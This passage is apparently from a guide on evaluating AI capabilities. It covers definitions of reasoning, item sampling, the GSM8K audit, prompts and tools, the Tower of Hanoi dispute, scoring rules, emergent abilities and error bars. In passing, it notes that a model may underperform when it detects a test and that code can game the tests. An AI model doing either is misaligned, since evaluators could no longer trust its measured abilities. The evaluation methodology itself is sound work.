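| Part | Example | Points available | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Work out who in a group of acquaintances is from Shanghai and has a master's degree | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Induction | Find the rule behind a pattern | 4 | 0 | 2 |
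| Theory of mind | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Planning | Fit three cities into a 14-day trip | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adaptation | Sort cards by an unstated rule, using only feedback | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Hendrycks and colleagues put GSM8K under mathematical ability, not reasoning. A model gets full marks in arithmetic if it scores above 95% on the benchmark and passes checks for memorisation and robustness. Its GSM8K result adds nothing to its reasoning score, although many developers present the benchmark as a test of reasoning. The boundary between the two abilities is not sharp, since the paper also says that advanced mathematics requires both.

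GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%. These totals depend on how the list separates abilities. CHC theory treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one broad ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. GPT-5 scored 0 out of 10 for storage and 4 out of 10 for retrieval. If the list combined these two and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5's total would rise to about 61%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired because it could not form new memories, and they recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

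A definition this detailed can still leave important questions open. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the paper does not state whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted. Both papers start from CHC theory, but they describe slightly different constructs. Freiesleben expects reasoning to be unrelated to emotional and social intelligence, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give a fifth of the reasoning score to theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or want. A reasoning test built to Hendrycks and colleagues' definition might therefore fail a check based on Freiesleben's. Hendrycks and colleagues' own results could not settle the matter, because two models are far too few to show which abilities go together.

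### Reasoning as search

A tester can also define reasoning by how a model reaches its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a model can reach a correct answer.

Memorisation is reproducing a sequence of tokens that the model has seen before, almost exactly. It usually fails if the wording changes much. For example, one question asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Anyone who has never met the term "appeal to ignorance" would find the answer very hard to work out.

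Comprehension, in their sense, means answering from learned associations that still work when the question is reworded. In one item, Sammy wanted to go where the people were, and the model has to choose where he might go. It can pick the right option just by linking "people" to "populated areas", with no intermediate steps. This meaning of comprehension is much weaker than the ordinary one.

Reasoning is a search for a chain of intermediate ideas that connects the question to the answer. Nwadike and colleagues trace this view to the philosopher John Locke, who wrote that the mind searches for intervening ideas when it cannot compare two ideas directly. They write the process as a series of states. From the input x, the system computes s<sub>1</sub> = f<sub>1</sub>(x), then s<sub>2</sub> = f<sub>2</sub>(s<sub>1</sub>), and so on, until a test H(x, s<sub>k</sub>) shows that it has reached the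 goal. Even a process with many steps is a search only if the choice of each step, and the decision to stop, depend on the results of earlier steps.

The travel problem in the table above is an example. The traveller wants to spend 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik, and has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The only direct flights are between London and each of the other two cities. A solver might try starting in Bucharest, then reject that plan because the traveller would leave on day 5 and miss the friend. Starting in Reykjavik works, with a flight to London on day 7 and another to Bucharest on day 10, if a day of travel counts towards both cities. Another set of dates could take more or fewer attempts, so no fixed number of steps would be enough for every version of the problem.

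A model does only a limited amount of step-by-step computation each time it produces a token. Nwadike and colleagues therefore argue that it cannot carry out a search of unlimited length in one go, but that it can if it writes down intermediate results and builds on them. They want testers to check that these written steps are valid, meaning correct and consistent with one another, and faithful, meaning that the model relied on them. There is a separate dispute about whether written steps are good enough evidence. Nwadike and colleagues accept that reasoning can also happen internally, so a lack of written steps does not show that a model cannot reason.

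Under their definition, no item is a reasoning item for every model. They compare a model trained on 3 GSM8K-style problems with one trained on 10,000. The first may have to search for the solution to its next problem, while the second may complete a familiar pattern. To tell which is happening, a tester needs to know something about the training data as well as the test.

### When the two definitions disagree

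Both definitions exclude problems that a model can solve out of habit. A tester who uses the CHC definition needs a wide range of tasks and can score them by their answers. But a tester who defines reasoning as search could use a single type of problem, as long as it came in versions that needed different numbers of steps and the tester could inspect the model's working.

Different definitions can also lead to opposite verdicts on the same model. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 full marks for arithmetic, including word problems, and 0 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning. Suppose GPT-4 had solved an unfamiliar word problem by writing out correct steps, and changing one step would have changed its answer accordingly. By the standard of Nwadike and colleagues, that would be good evidence of reasoning, but it would not have raised the reasoning score Hendrycks and colleagues gave.

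The opposite case is a model trained on vast numbers of syllogisms, travel problems and stories about shoppers. It could earn most of the ten points through association, with very little search. Hendrycks and colleagues would not want to count that as reasoning either, and they tell evaluators to reword questions to guard against it. But association, as Nwadike and colleagues use the term, survives rewording, so rewording would catch a model that had memorised the answers but could miss one that had learned the type of question.

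Which definition is better depends on the question being asked. The CHC list is more useful for finding out how broad a model's abilities are, and the search definition for finding out whether a model can still solve a familiar kind of problem when it gets longer. Anyone reporting that a model "can reason" should state which definition the tester used.

### Human tests or new ones

Sühr and colleagues argue against using human psychological tests on language models, even when the definition of the ability comes from human psychology. The makers of these tests choose the items and interpret the scores using data from a particular population. Nobody would use the SAT, an American university admissions test, to assess small children, and a language model differs from the intended test-takers far more than a child does.

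They want testers to check for measurement invariance. In a simple model of a test, a person's answer to item i is X<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>ξ + ε<sub>i</sub>, where ξ is the strength of the trait, α<sub>i</sub> is a baseline, ε<sub>i</sub> is random noise, and λ<sub>i</sub> (the loading) is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. A test is invariant between two groups if people with the same ξ have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Without invariance, people from different groups who get the same score may differ in the strength of the trait.

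Sühr and colleagues tried this with a personality questionnaire. One item, meant to measure open-mindedness, asks whether the person is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so open-mindedness accounted for about 36% (0.60 squared) of the variation in answers. When they gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 a hundred times, the loading was 0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation.

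This is a clear warning against inferring a personality from GPT-4's answers, but it is weaker evidence about tests of ability. The human figure describes differences between people, while the GPT-4 figure describes random variation between runs of one model, so there is no strong reason to expect them to have the same structure. The authors call it disputable to treat a model as a population. They had to drop 18 of the 60 items from the analysis because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

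They propose developing new constructs that capture how AI models differ from one another. Some might overlap with human traits, and others might have no human counterpart. Freiesleben objects that people who hear that a model is good at "reasoning" will understand the word as they would for a person, and will expect the related abilities that usually come with it. Starting from a human theory keeps the technical meaning close to the one the audience will assume. Freiesleben accepts that the network for models may eventually have to differ from the human one.

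The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Freiesleben does not think that testers can simply give models an existing IQ test, partly because the questions may be in the training data, and Wallach and colleagues also warn against transferring human tests naively. Sühr and colleagues, in turn, say that a claim about a trait with a clear human counterpart has to make sense within the networks that psychologists have established for humans. Freiesleben's argument is a good reason to take the meaning of a human word from human psychology, but a much weaker reason to borrow the test questions. A tester who does not want to adopt the human network can describe the tasks plainly, or coin a new word and explain it.

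## Choosing the tasks, prompts and tools

A definition usually covers far more items than anyone can run. A tester could try all 8,100 pairs of two-digit integers, but the number of possible word problems that take two to eight steps is unlimited. Any test of word problems therefore uses a sample, and what the score can show depends on how the tester chose that sample.

### Drawing the items

In a random sample, every item in the range has the same chance of selection. The share the model gets right estimates its accuracy on the whole range, with an error the tester can calculate. To draw the sample, the tester needs a list of the items in the range or a program that generates them. That is easy for pairs of numbers, but nobody has a list of all English word problems. A tester might instead draw at random from ten school textbooks, and the result would apply to the problems in those textbooks.

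A random sample contains few items of any rare kind. If 3% of the problems take eight steps, a sample of 100 will have about three of them, which is too few to tell how well the model does on problems of that length. In stratified sampling, the tester divides the range into groups and draws a set number from each, such as 50 problems of every length from two steps to eight. This gives a usable score for each length. To estimate the score on the whole range, the tester has to weight each group by how common it is, because a plain average would count the eight-step problems far too heavily.

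Targeted sampling means picking items for a purpose. For example, to test whether a model can combine conflicting accounts, a tester might collect news reports that disagree. Criterion sampling is similar, but the tester applies a fixed rule, such as keeping only recent papers, to a larger collection. Both methods are good for finding weaknesses, but the score applies to the kind of item selected and may be far from the model's success rate on ordinary items.

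Convenience sampling means using whatever tasks are at hand, often from an old exam. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Because students sit it without a calculator, its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on them would not predict how it does with larger numbers, on which language models do worse.

In a review of 445 benchmarks, 55.2% used targeted sampling for at least some items, 46.2% used criterion sampling and 17.1% used random sampling. Convenience sampling was the only method in 12.3%. The total share that used convenience sampling is either 27% or about 39%, because the paper describes 27.0% in one place as the share that used it alongside other methods and in another as the share that used it at all.

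### An audit of GSM8K

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for benchmark designers, and they check GSM8K against all of them.

| Recommendation | What the makers of GSM8K did | What the reviewers would add |
|---|---|---|
| Define the ability | Named informal reasoning as the ability and school problems with basic arithmetic as the task | A rating of how much reading and how much reasoning each problem demands |
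| Measure only that ability | Gave their own models a calculator | Answers written as expressions, which the scoring program works out |
| Choose representative items | Gave the problem writers varied starting prompts and had people check the results | Reworded versions of the questions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Wrote every item from scratch | Nothing |
| Prepare for contamination | No safeguard that the audit mentions | Secret items, and a unique string that developers can search for in training data |
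| Use statistics | Used a large sample and repeated runs | Nothing |
| Analyse the errors | No analysis | A classification of errors, which other researchers later made |
| Justify the test | Explained how it improves on older problem sets | An account of how such problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

The suggestion about expressions is probably the most useful. In the problem about Beth's cookies, a model that writes 4 × 24 ÷ 16 has done all the reasoning, and a scoring program can calculate the answer, 6. Every team that runs the test would then treat arithmetic the same way, whether or not it could give the model a calculator.

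The audit is fairly lenient about sampling. Varied prompts help writers produce varied problems, but those problems are still not a random sample of school mathematics, so a GSM8K score strictly applies only to the kinds of problems its writers tended to invent.

### Isolating the ability

A model can fail a reasoning item because it misreads the question or doesn't know a fact that the question assumes. Bean and colleagues recommend testing comprehension and background knowledge separately. If an item asks whether a contract breaks a particular law, the tester can first ask the model what the law says, then adjust the score for items where it did not know. Structured answer formats can also be difficult in themselves, and 21.1% of the benchmarks in the review required one. A tester can set very easy questions in the same format to see whether the model can produce it, or let the model retry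 after a formatting mistake. If a second language model extracts the answers, someone should check that it does so correctly.

A control item requires everything the original item does except the target ability. For the cookie problem, a control might be "Beth shares 96 cookies equally among 16 people. How many does each person get?" This needs the same reading, division and answer format, but only one step. If a model gets the controls right and the originals wrong, the extra steps are probably the cause. If it also fails the controls, the tester learns very little about its reasoning.

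Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, built controls into a puzzle about hidden rules. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) Each rule depends on three of twelve switches and fires when all three are on. The model gets a list of known rules and 32 rows of zeros and ones showing which switches are on and which rules are active. Each row is labeled 1 if an odd number of active rules fired and 0 otherwise. One unknown rule is active in every row, and the model has to find its three switches by working out what the known rules contributed to each label and removing it. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

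Adding known rules makes the computation longer without changing the kind of answer, so items with few rules act as controls for items with many. Koplow and colleagues also wrote programs that tried to solve the puzzle using only part of the information. None succeeded with 31 or more known rules, so a model is unlikely to succeed by ignoring the rules or the rows.

### Getting the best out of a model

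Testers can raise a model's score in several ways without changing the items. The simplest is to change the prompt. Worked examples with written steps, for instance, tripled PaLM's score on GSM8K. Asking for shorter answers can also have a large effect. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, ran 31 older open models on 1,485 items and picked out 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Hakim then told some of the models to use fewer than 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.3%.

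Hakim concludes that ordinary prompts had hidden what the large models could do. That may be partly right, but the selection of items could also explain some of the change. The large models had done unusually badly on these items and the small ones unusually well, so almost any new prompt might have moved both groups back towards their normal scores. Testing the short-answer prompt on a random sample of the other 1,370 items would help to separate the two explanations.

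Another setting is the reasoning budget, the number of tokens a model may use before answering. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. Both got the same total number of tokens, and an item counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The ordinary versions did about as well on an older set of competition problems, but fell behind on the 2024 AIME and further behind on the 2025 one. If a comparison ignores the budget, the effect of extra tokens can therefore look like greater ability, though on the newer exams a gap remained even with equal budgets.

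Tools can matter much more. Koplow and colleagues gave their puzzle to OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with and without the means to write and run code:

| Known rules | Sol 5.6 without code | Sol 5.6 with code | Opus 4.8 without code | Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

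Server errors stopped another four of Sol's attempts at the largest size, and it still scores 88% if those count as failures. To find out why code helps, the team let two small Qwen models solve one step with code, then told them they could no longer run any. Both scored below 1% on the next step, even though the working program was still in the conversation and they had three chances to revise their answers. Having the right method in front of them was not enough, so the benefit came from the computer carrying it out.

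The software around a model can also split up a task and combine several attempts. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that gives each step of a puzzle to a separate run of a model. For every step, it collects answers until one leads the others by a set number of votes, and it discards responses that show signs of trouble. The system completed more than a million steps without a mistake. It is hard to say how much of that success is due to the model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists this question among the field's open problems.

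Repeated attempts help a user only if there is a way to pick out the right answer, but a tester can also use them to identify the kind of failure. Bean and colleagues cite a test in which the best results came from responses the model rarely produced. The model could therefore solve the tasks, but was unlikely to do so on any one try.

A tester can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. This method is powerful, but its results are hard to interpret. If a model that always failed the task always succeeds after training on a few dozen examples, it probably had most of the ability already. If it needs 100,000 examples, the training may have taught the ability from scratch, and the result is weak evidence about what the model could do before.

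### Which score answers which claim

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which the player must work out how unfamiliar game-like environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

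The 100% score is the right one to use for a claim about what Astra can do, so the points Astra lost in the standard setup were not evidence that it couldn't do the tasks. For a claim about how well models handle software that nobody has adapted to them, the right comparison is between Astra's 70.3% and Claude's 79%.

These scores do not show which model can perform better, because only Astra was tested with a setup adapted to it. A company choosing between the models should care most about scores from software like its own.

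### When a failure counts as inability

A tester should look for other explanations before concluding that a model cannot do something. The items must have solutions, and the answers must fit within the output limit. The model should pass the control items, and its outputs should look like attempts at the task. If it still fails with a good prompt, a generous budget and suitable tools, and further effort no longer raises the score, the tester can reasonably conclude that the model cannot do the task under those conditions. Even so, a model may underperform because it detects that it is in a test.

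Showing that a product cannot do something takes less work than showing that the underlying model cannot. Harding and Sharadin point out that when people use a model through a web application, the developer has usually fixed everything except the prompt. The tester then only has to search over prompts. Some customer-service tools offer a fixed menu of questions, which leaves the tester nothing to vary.

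### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Apple's paper is best known for its puzzle experiments, which led to a public argument about whether they had revealed a limit of the models or of the test. The main puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of n disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

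The player has to move the other n − 1 disks out of the way before moving the largest disk, then move them all back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves. That is 7 moves for three disks, 255 for eight, 1,023 for ten and over a million for twenty.

Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They took 25 samples at each puzzle size, and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens but no tools. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, but all the models' scores fell to about zero as the number of disks grew. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that current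 approaches may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a widely shared reply written mostly by Claude Opus, estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens. At that rate, twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen about 82,000, so no model could have written out the larger solutions within the limit. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for fifteen disks, several models usually got it right, although there were too few trials for a precise figure.

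Lawsen also found that some items in another puzzle had no solution. In that puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three, this is impossible for six or more pairs, but the Apple team marked the models wrong for failing to do it. In the prompt for a third puzzle, which involves stacking blocks, the team asked for the shortest solution, but its scoring program accepted any valid one. The models may have been working on a much harder problem than the one the team was scoring.

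Lawsen later said that the reply was a joke full of errors, according to the news site The Decoder. Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, used this to defend Apple's results. But the reply could still contain correct arithmetic, and the revised version of the Apple paper leaves out the Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs.

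The Apple team's strongest answer is that the models failed long before they reached the token limit. An eight-disk solution takes 255 moves, or only about 2,550 tokens, and the first mistake typically came around move 40. Lawsen accepts that scores collapsed well below the limit and suggests that the models ended their answers early, but that would not explain a wrong move so near the beginning.

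*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

The river-crossing results held up less well. Once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the impossible items, Gemini solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four. The number of pairs overstates the difficulty of these puzzles, because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others across, one pair at a time. The hardest items were smaller, with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues reply that their models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves. But Gemini had little trouble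 with puzzles of that size, so the failure seems to have been a weakness of particular models rather than of reasoning models in general.

The sudden collapse on the Tower of Hanoi is also weaker evidence of a barrier than it looks. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would finish the five-disk puzzle in 73% of attempts, the eight-disk puzzle in 8%, and the ten-disk puzzle in about 0.003%, even though its skill at each move stays the same. The real models were less regular than this, since Claude went wrong before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten. One possible reason, reported in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), is that models' own earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely. *LEAD* (2026) likewise attributes many failures on long puzzles to errors in carrying out a plan rather than an inability to make one.

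That fits Apple's finding that supplying the method did not help, and the success of the million-step system, which solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks by handling one move at a time. The puzzle is a poor test of reasoning anyway under the search definition from Nwadike and colleagues, because a solver who knows the method can find each move by a fixed rule.

The two sides also disagreed about tools. Shojaee and colleagues banned them for the same reason a teacher might ban software from an exam on integration. They add that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model that writes one may only be recalling it. Lawrence Chan of METR, which evaluates AI models, asked in a post quoted by The Decoder why anyone should judge the model alone when chatbots already come with a code interpreter. Apple's ban suits a claim about what a model can work out unaided,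 but a test of what people can get done with the model should allow tools.

A narrower claim than Apple's still holds. The reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a few hundred simple steps without tools, even when they had the method and plenty of room to write. Koplow and colleagues' results show that newer models still have some trouble when they can't use code, although the puzzle in that study requires much more computation than the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

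## Scoring the answers and stating the uncertainty

In Apple's Tower of Hanoi test, a response with one illegal move among 255 counted as a failure, the same as an empty response. A scoring program could have counted the correct moves before the first mistake instead. The choice of rule can determine whether the same outputs look like total failure or partial success, so the rule has to suit the claim being tested.

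### The errors each rule makes

The most common scoring rule is exact match, which GSM8K uses for its final numbers. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks used it for at least some items, and 40.7% used only exact match. Partial credit appeared in 20.9%, grading by another language model in 17.1%, and human ratings in 13.0%. To score code written by a model, testers usually run it against a set of tests.

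| Rule | Good work it can reject | Bad work it can accept |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A right answer in an unexpected form | A right answer from a guess or faulty reasoning |
| Partial credit | A right answer that shares few words with the key | A near miss that is useless in practice |
| Program tests | Working code that breaks a requirement nobody stated | Code that fails only on untested cases, or that games the tests |
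| Human graders | An unfamiliar but valid solution | A fluent answer whose mistake takes time or expertise to find |
| Model graders | A right answer that the grading model misjudges | A wrong answer that resembles the key |

Exact match also needs a program to find the final answer in the response. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, recorded the faults in their own software as they tested two small open models on five safety benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, their first program found an answer in only 44% of one model's responses and marked the rest wrong, so the score largely reflected how well the program found answers. They introduced another fault while repairing it. The new program looked up only the model's most probable tokens, and when none of the answer options was among them, rewording a question seemed to have no effect. Neither fault was visible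 in the final numbers. A tester should therefore report how many responses the program could read, and check a sample by hand.

Model graders need checking too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade answers to questions that are easy for people. Claude Fable 5.2 then reviewed the answers Gemini had marked wrong and flagged about 3% as possibly correct. Like most of the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, this check covered only answers marked wrong, so it could not find wrong answers that had been marked correct. A better check is for two people to grade the same random sample of answers marked correct and answers marked wrong. Their disagreements also show how reliable human grading is as the standard.

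### Wrong answer keys

Even a perfect grader gives wrong results if the answer key is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Somebody who solved all 99 correctly would score about 84%.

Wrong keys matter most when scores are high. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, and two models really solve 99% and 97% of the items. They will score about 94% and 92%, so their error rates will look similar even though the first model makes a third as many mistakes as the second. A score well above 95% would be suspicious, because a model could reach it only by agreeing with wrong keys. It might have memorised them, or made the same mistakes as the people who wrote them.

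### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scores

The choice of scoring rule was central to a dispute about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better. If abilities appear this suddenly, tests of small models give little warning of what larger ones will do, including anything dangerous.

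*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring rule produces many of the sudden jumps in measured ability as models get larger. Suppose an answer has five tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match requires all five, so the chance of credit is p<sup>5</sup>.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number right out of five | Chance that all five are right |
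|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.59 |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last one stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. On a 20-item test, a model with a 3% chance of credit on each item would score zero more than half the time, and would then seem to lack the ability entirely.

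Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on the scoring rule, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four sizes of GPT-3. The jump appeared under exact match, but when they counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs, the models improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps occurred under exact match or a multiple-choice rule, both of which are all-or-nothing. That figure is weak evidence alone, because those rules may be the most common. Rescoring gave stronger evidence, as LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. The team also created jumps in image classifiers that had improved smoothly, by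 requiring them to get several images right in a row.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that larger models assigned more probability to the right answers even among small models whose scores stayed flat. But they considered the scoring rule an incomplete explanation at best, partly because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where the answer is not a long string. Schaeffer and colleagues can reply that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing.

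Other critics questioned how the team had identified jumps. The team's emergence score divides the range of a model family's results by the typical step between neighbouring sizes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 and the typical step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5, too low to count as a jump. The survey adds that some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, still show jumps when the metric is changed. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the abilities remain unpredictable in one sense, because the team's paper does not explain which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when. A jump in exact match can also matter a great deal to a user even if the underlying improvement was gradual, because a sum with four of its five digits right is still wrong.

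Later experiments suggest both sides were partly right. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared them by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. On four of twelve test sets, including MMLU and GSM8K, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. They rescored two of these, MMLU and a Chinese exam, using the probability of the correct option, and the threshold remained. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this need not mean the models were getting better at the task.

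Multiple-choice results are hard to forecast even with a smoother metric, because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*). If the probability of the right option rises from 0.30 to 0.40 while that of a wrong one rises from 0.35 to 0.45, the model still gets no credit.

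Luck in training could also explain the jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which affects the starting parameters and data order, and tested them on longer sums than any in training. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded, and the share of successful runs rose gradually with size. Researchers who train one model per size can therefore see a jump just because one run landed in the lower cluster and the next in the upper one. The clusters remained under a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them. Repeating this with hundreds of frontier models would be too expensive, so it is uncertain how much luck contributed to the original jumps.

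*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in ability but not all. A jump that appears only under exact match is weak evidence of a sudden change in ability. The evidence is much stronger if the jump also appears under a graded score, on a large test, and in several training runs.

### Once, on average or every time

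If a model attempts an item several times, the tester also has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose the model gets c of n attempts right, and the tester wants to know what would happen in k attempts drawn from those n. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The usual measures are below, with scores for n = 6, c = 5 and k = 4.

| Measure | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
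| Right at least once in k attempts | 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) | 100% |
| Right on average | c / n | 83% |
| Right on all k attempts | C(c, k) / C(n, k) | 33% |

Success in at least one of several attempts shows that the model can produce a solution at all, and the average success rate shows what a user can expect from a single request. Someone who wants to leave a model running unattended needs to know how often all of its attempts at a task succeed.

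Kelly and colleagues designed Humanity's First Exam to measure this last kind of success. Its 544 questions form 136 groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The team ran 18 models six times on every question, without tools. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Under the strictest measure, a group counts only if the model is right on four tries at each of the four variants, or 16 tries in total. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure. The strict measure also widens the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on full groups.

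The best models are less erratic than the 86% suggests. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries and 97.9% when one success in four was enough, so extra tries hardly helped it. It seems to have failed about 11 questions nearly every time, and because these were spread over about ten groups, it lost almost 8% of the groups. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Success on three variants is not good evidence that a model can do a fourth one that it always gets wrong, yet Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models rarely lack the underlying ability because they nearly always succeed at least once in a group.

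The questions are also not typical of easy questions, because the team kept only those that at least one earlier model had failed. People would not necessarily score 100% either. Human volunteers, with one try each, answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time. A person with that chance of being right on each of 16 independent tries would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. Human errors probably cluster on particular questions, which would raise the figure, but nobody measured it.

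Refusals matter more when a group counts only if every answer in it is correct, because one refusal fails the whole group. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0% on full groups, and would have scored 67.4% if every refusal and cut-off response had counted as correct.

### How far chance can move a score

Suppose a model gets 80% of 500 items right. If the tester drew the items independently and at random, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. This is the typical distance between the score on such a sample and the score on the full range of items. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 points, each way, from 76.5% to 83.5%. If the tester repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

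The simple formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model succeeds on all 136 groups in Humanity's First Exam, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model could never fail on another group. Kelly and colleagues therefore used the Wilson interval, which still works in such cases and gives a range of 97.3% to 100%. Such intervals don't account for wrong answer keys, a faulty scoring program or an unrepresentative choice of items, any of which can move a score by more than 3.5 points.

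Related items carry less information than independent ones. If the 500 items were 125 groups of four, and the model always got a whole group right or wrong together, the tester would have only 125 results, and the standard error would double to 3.6 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a clustered standard error, which grows with the correlation between results in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula.

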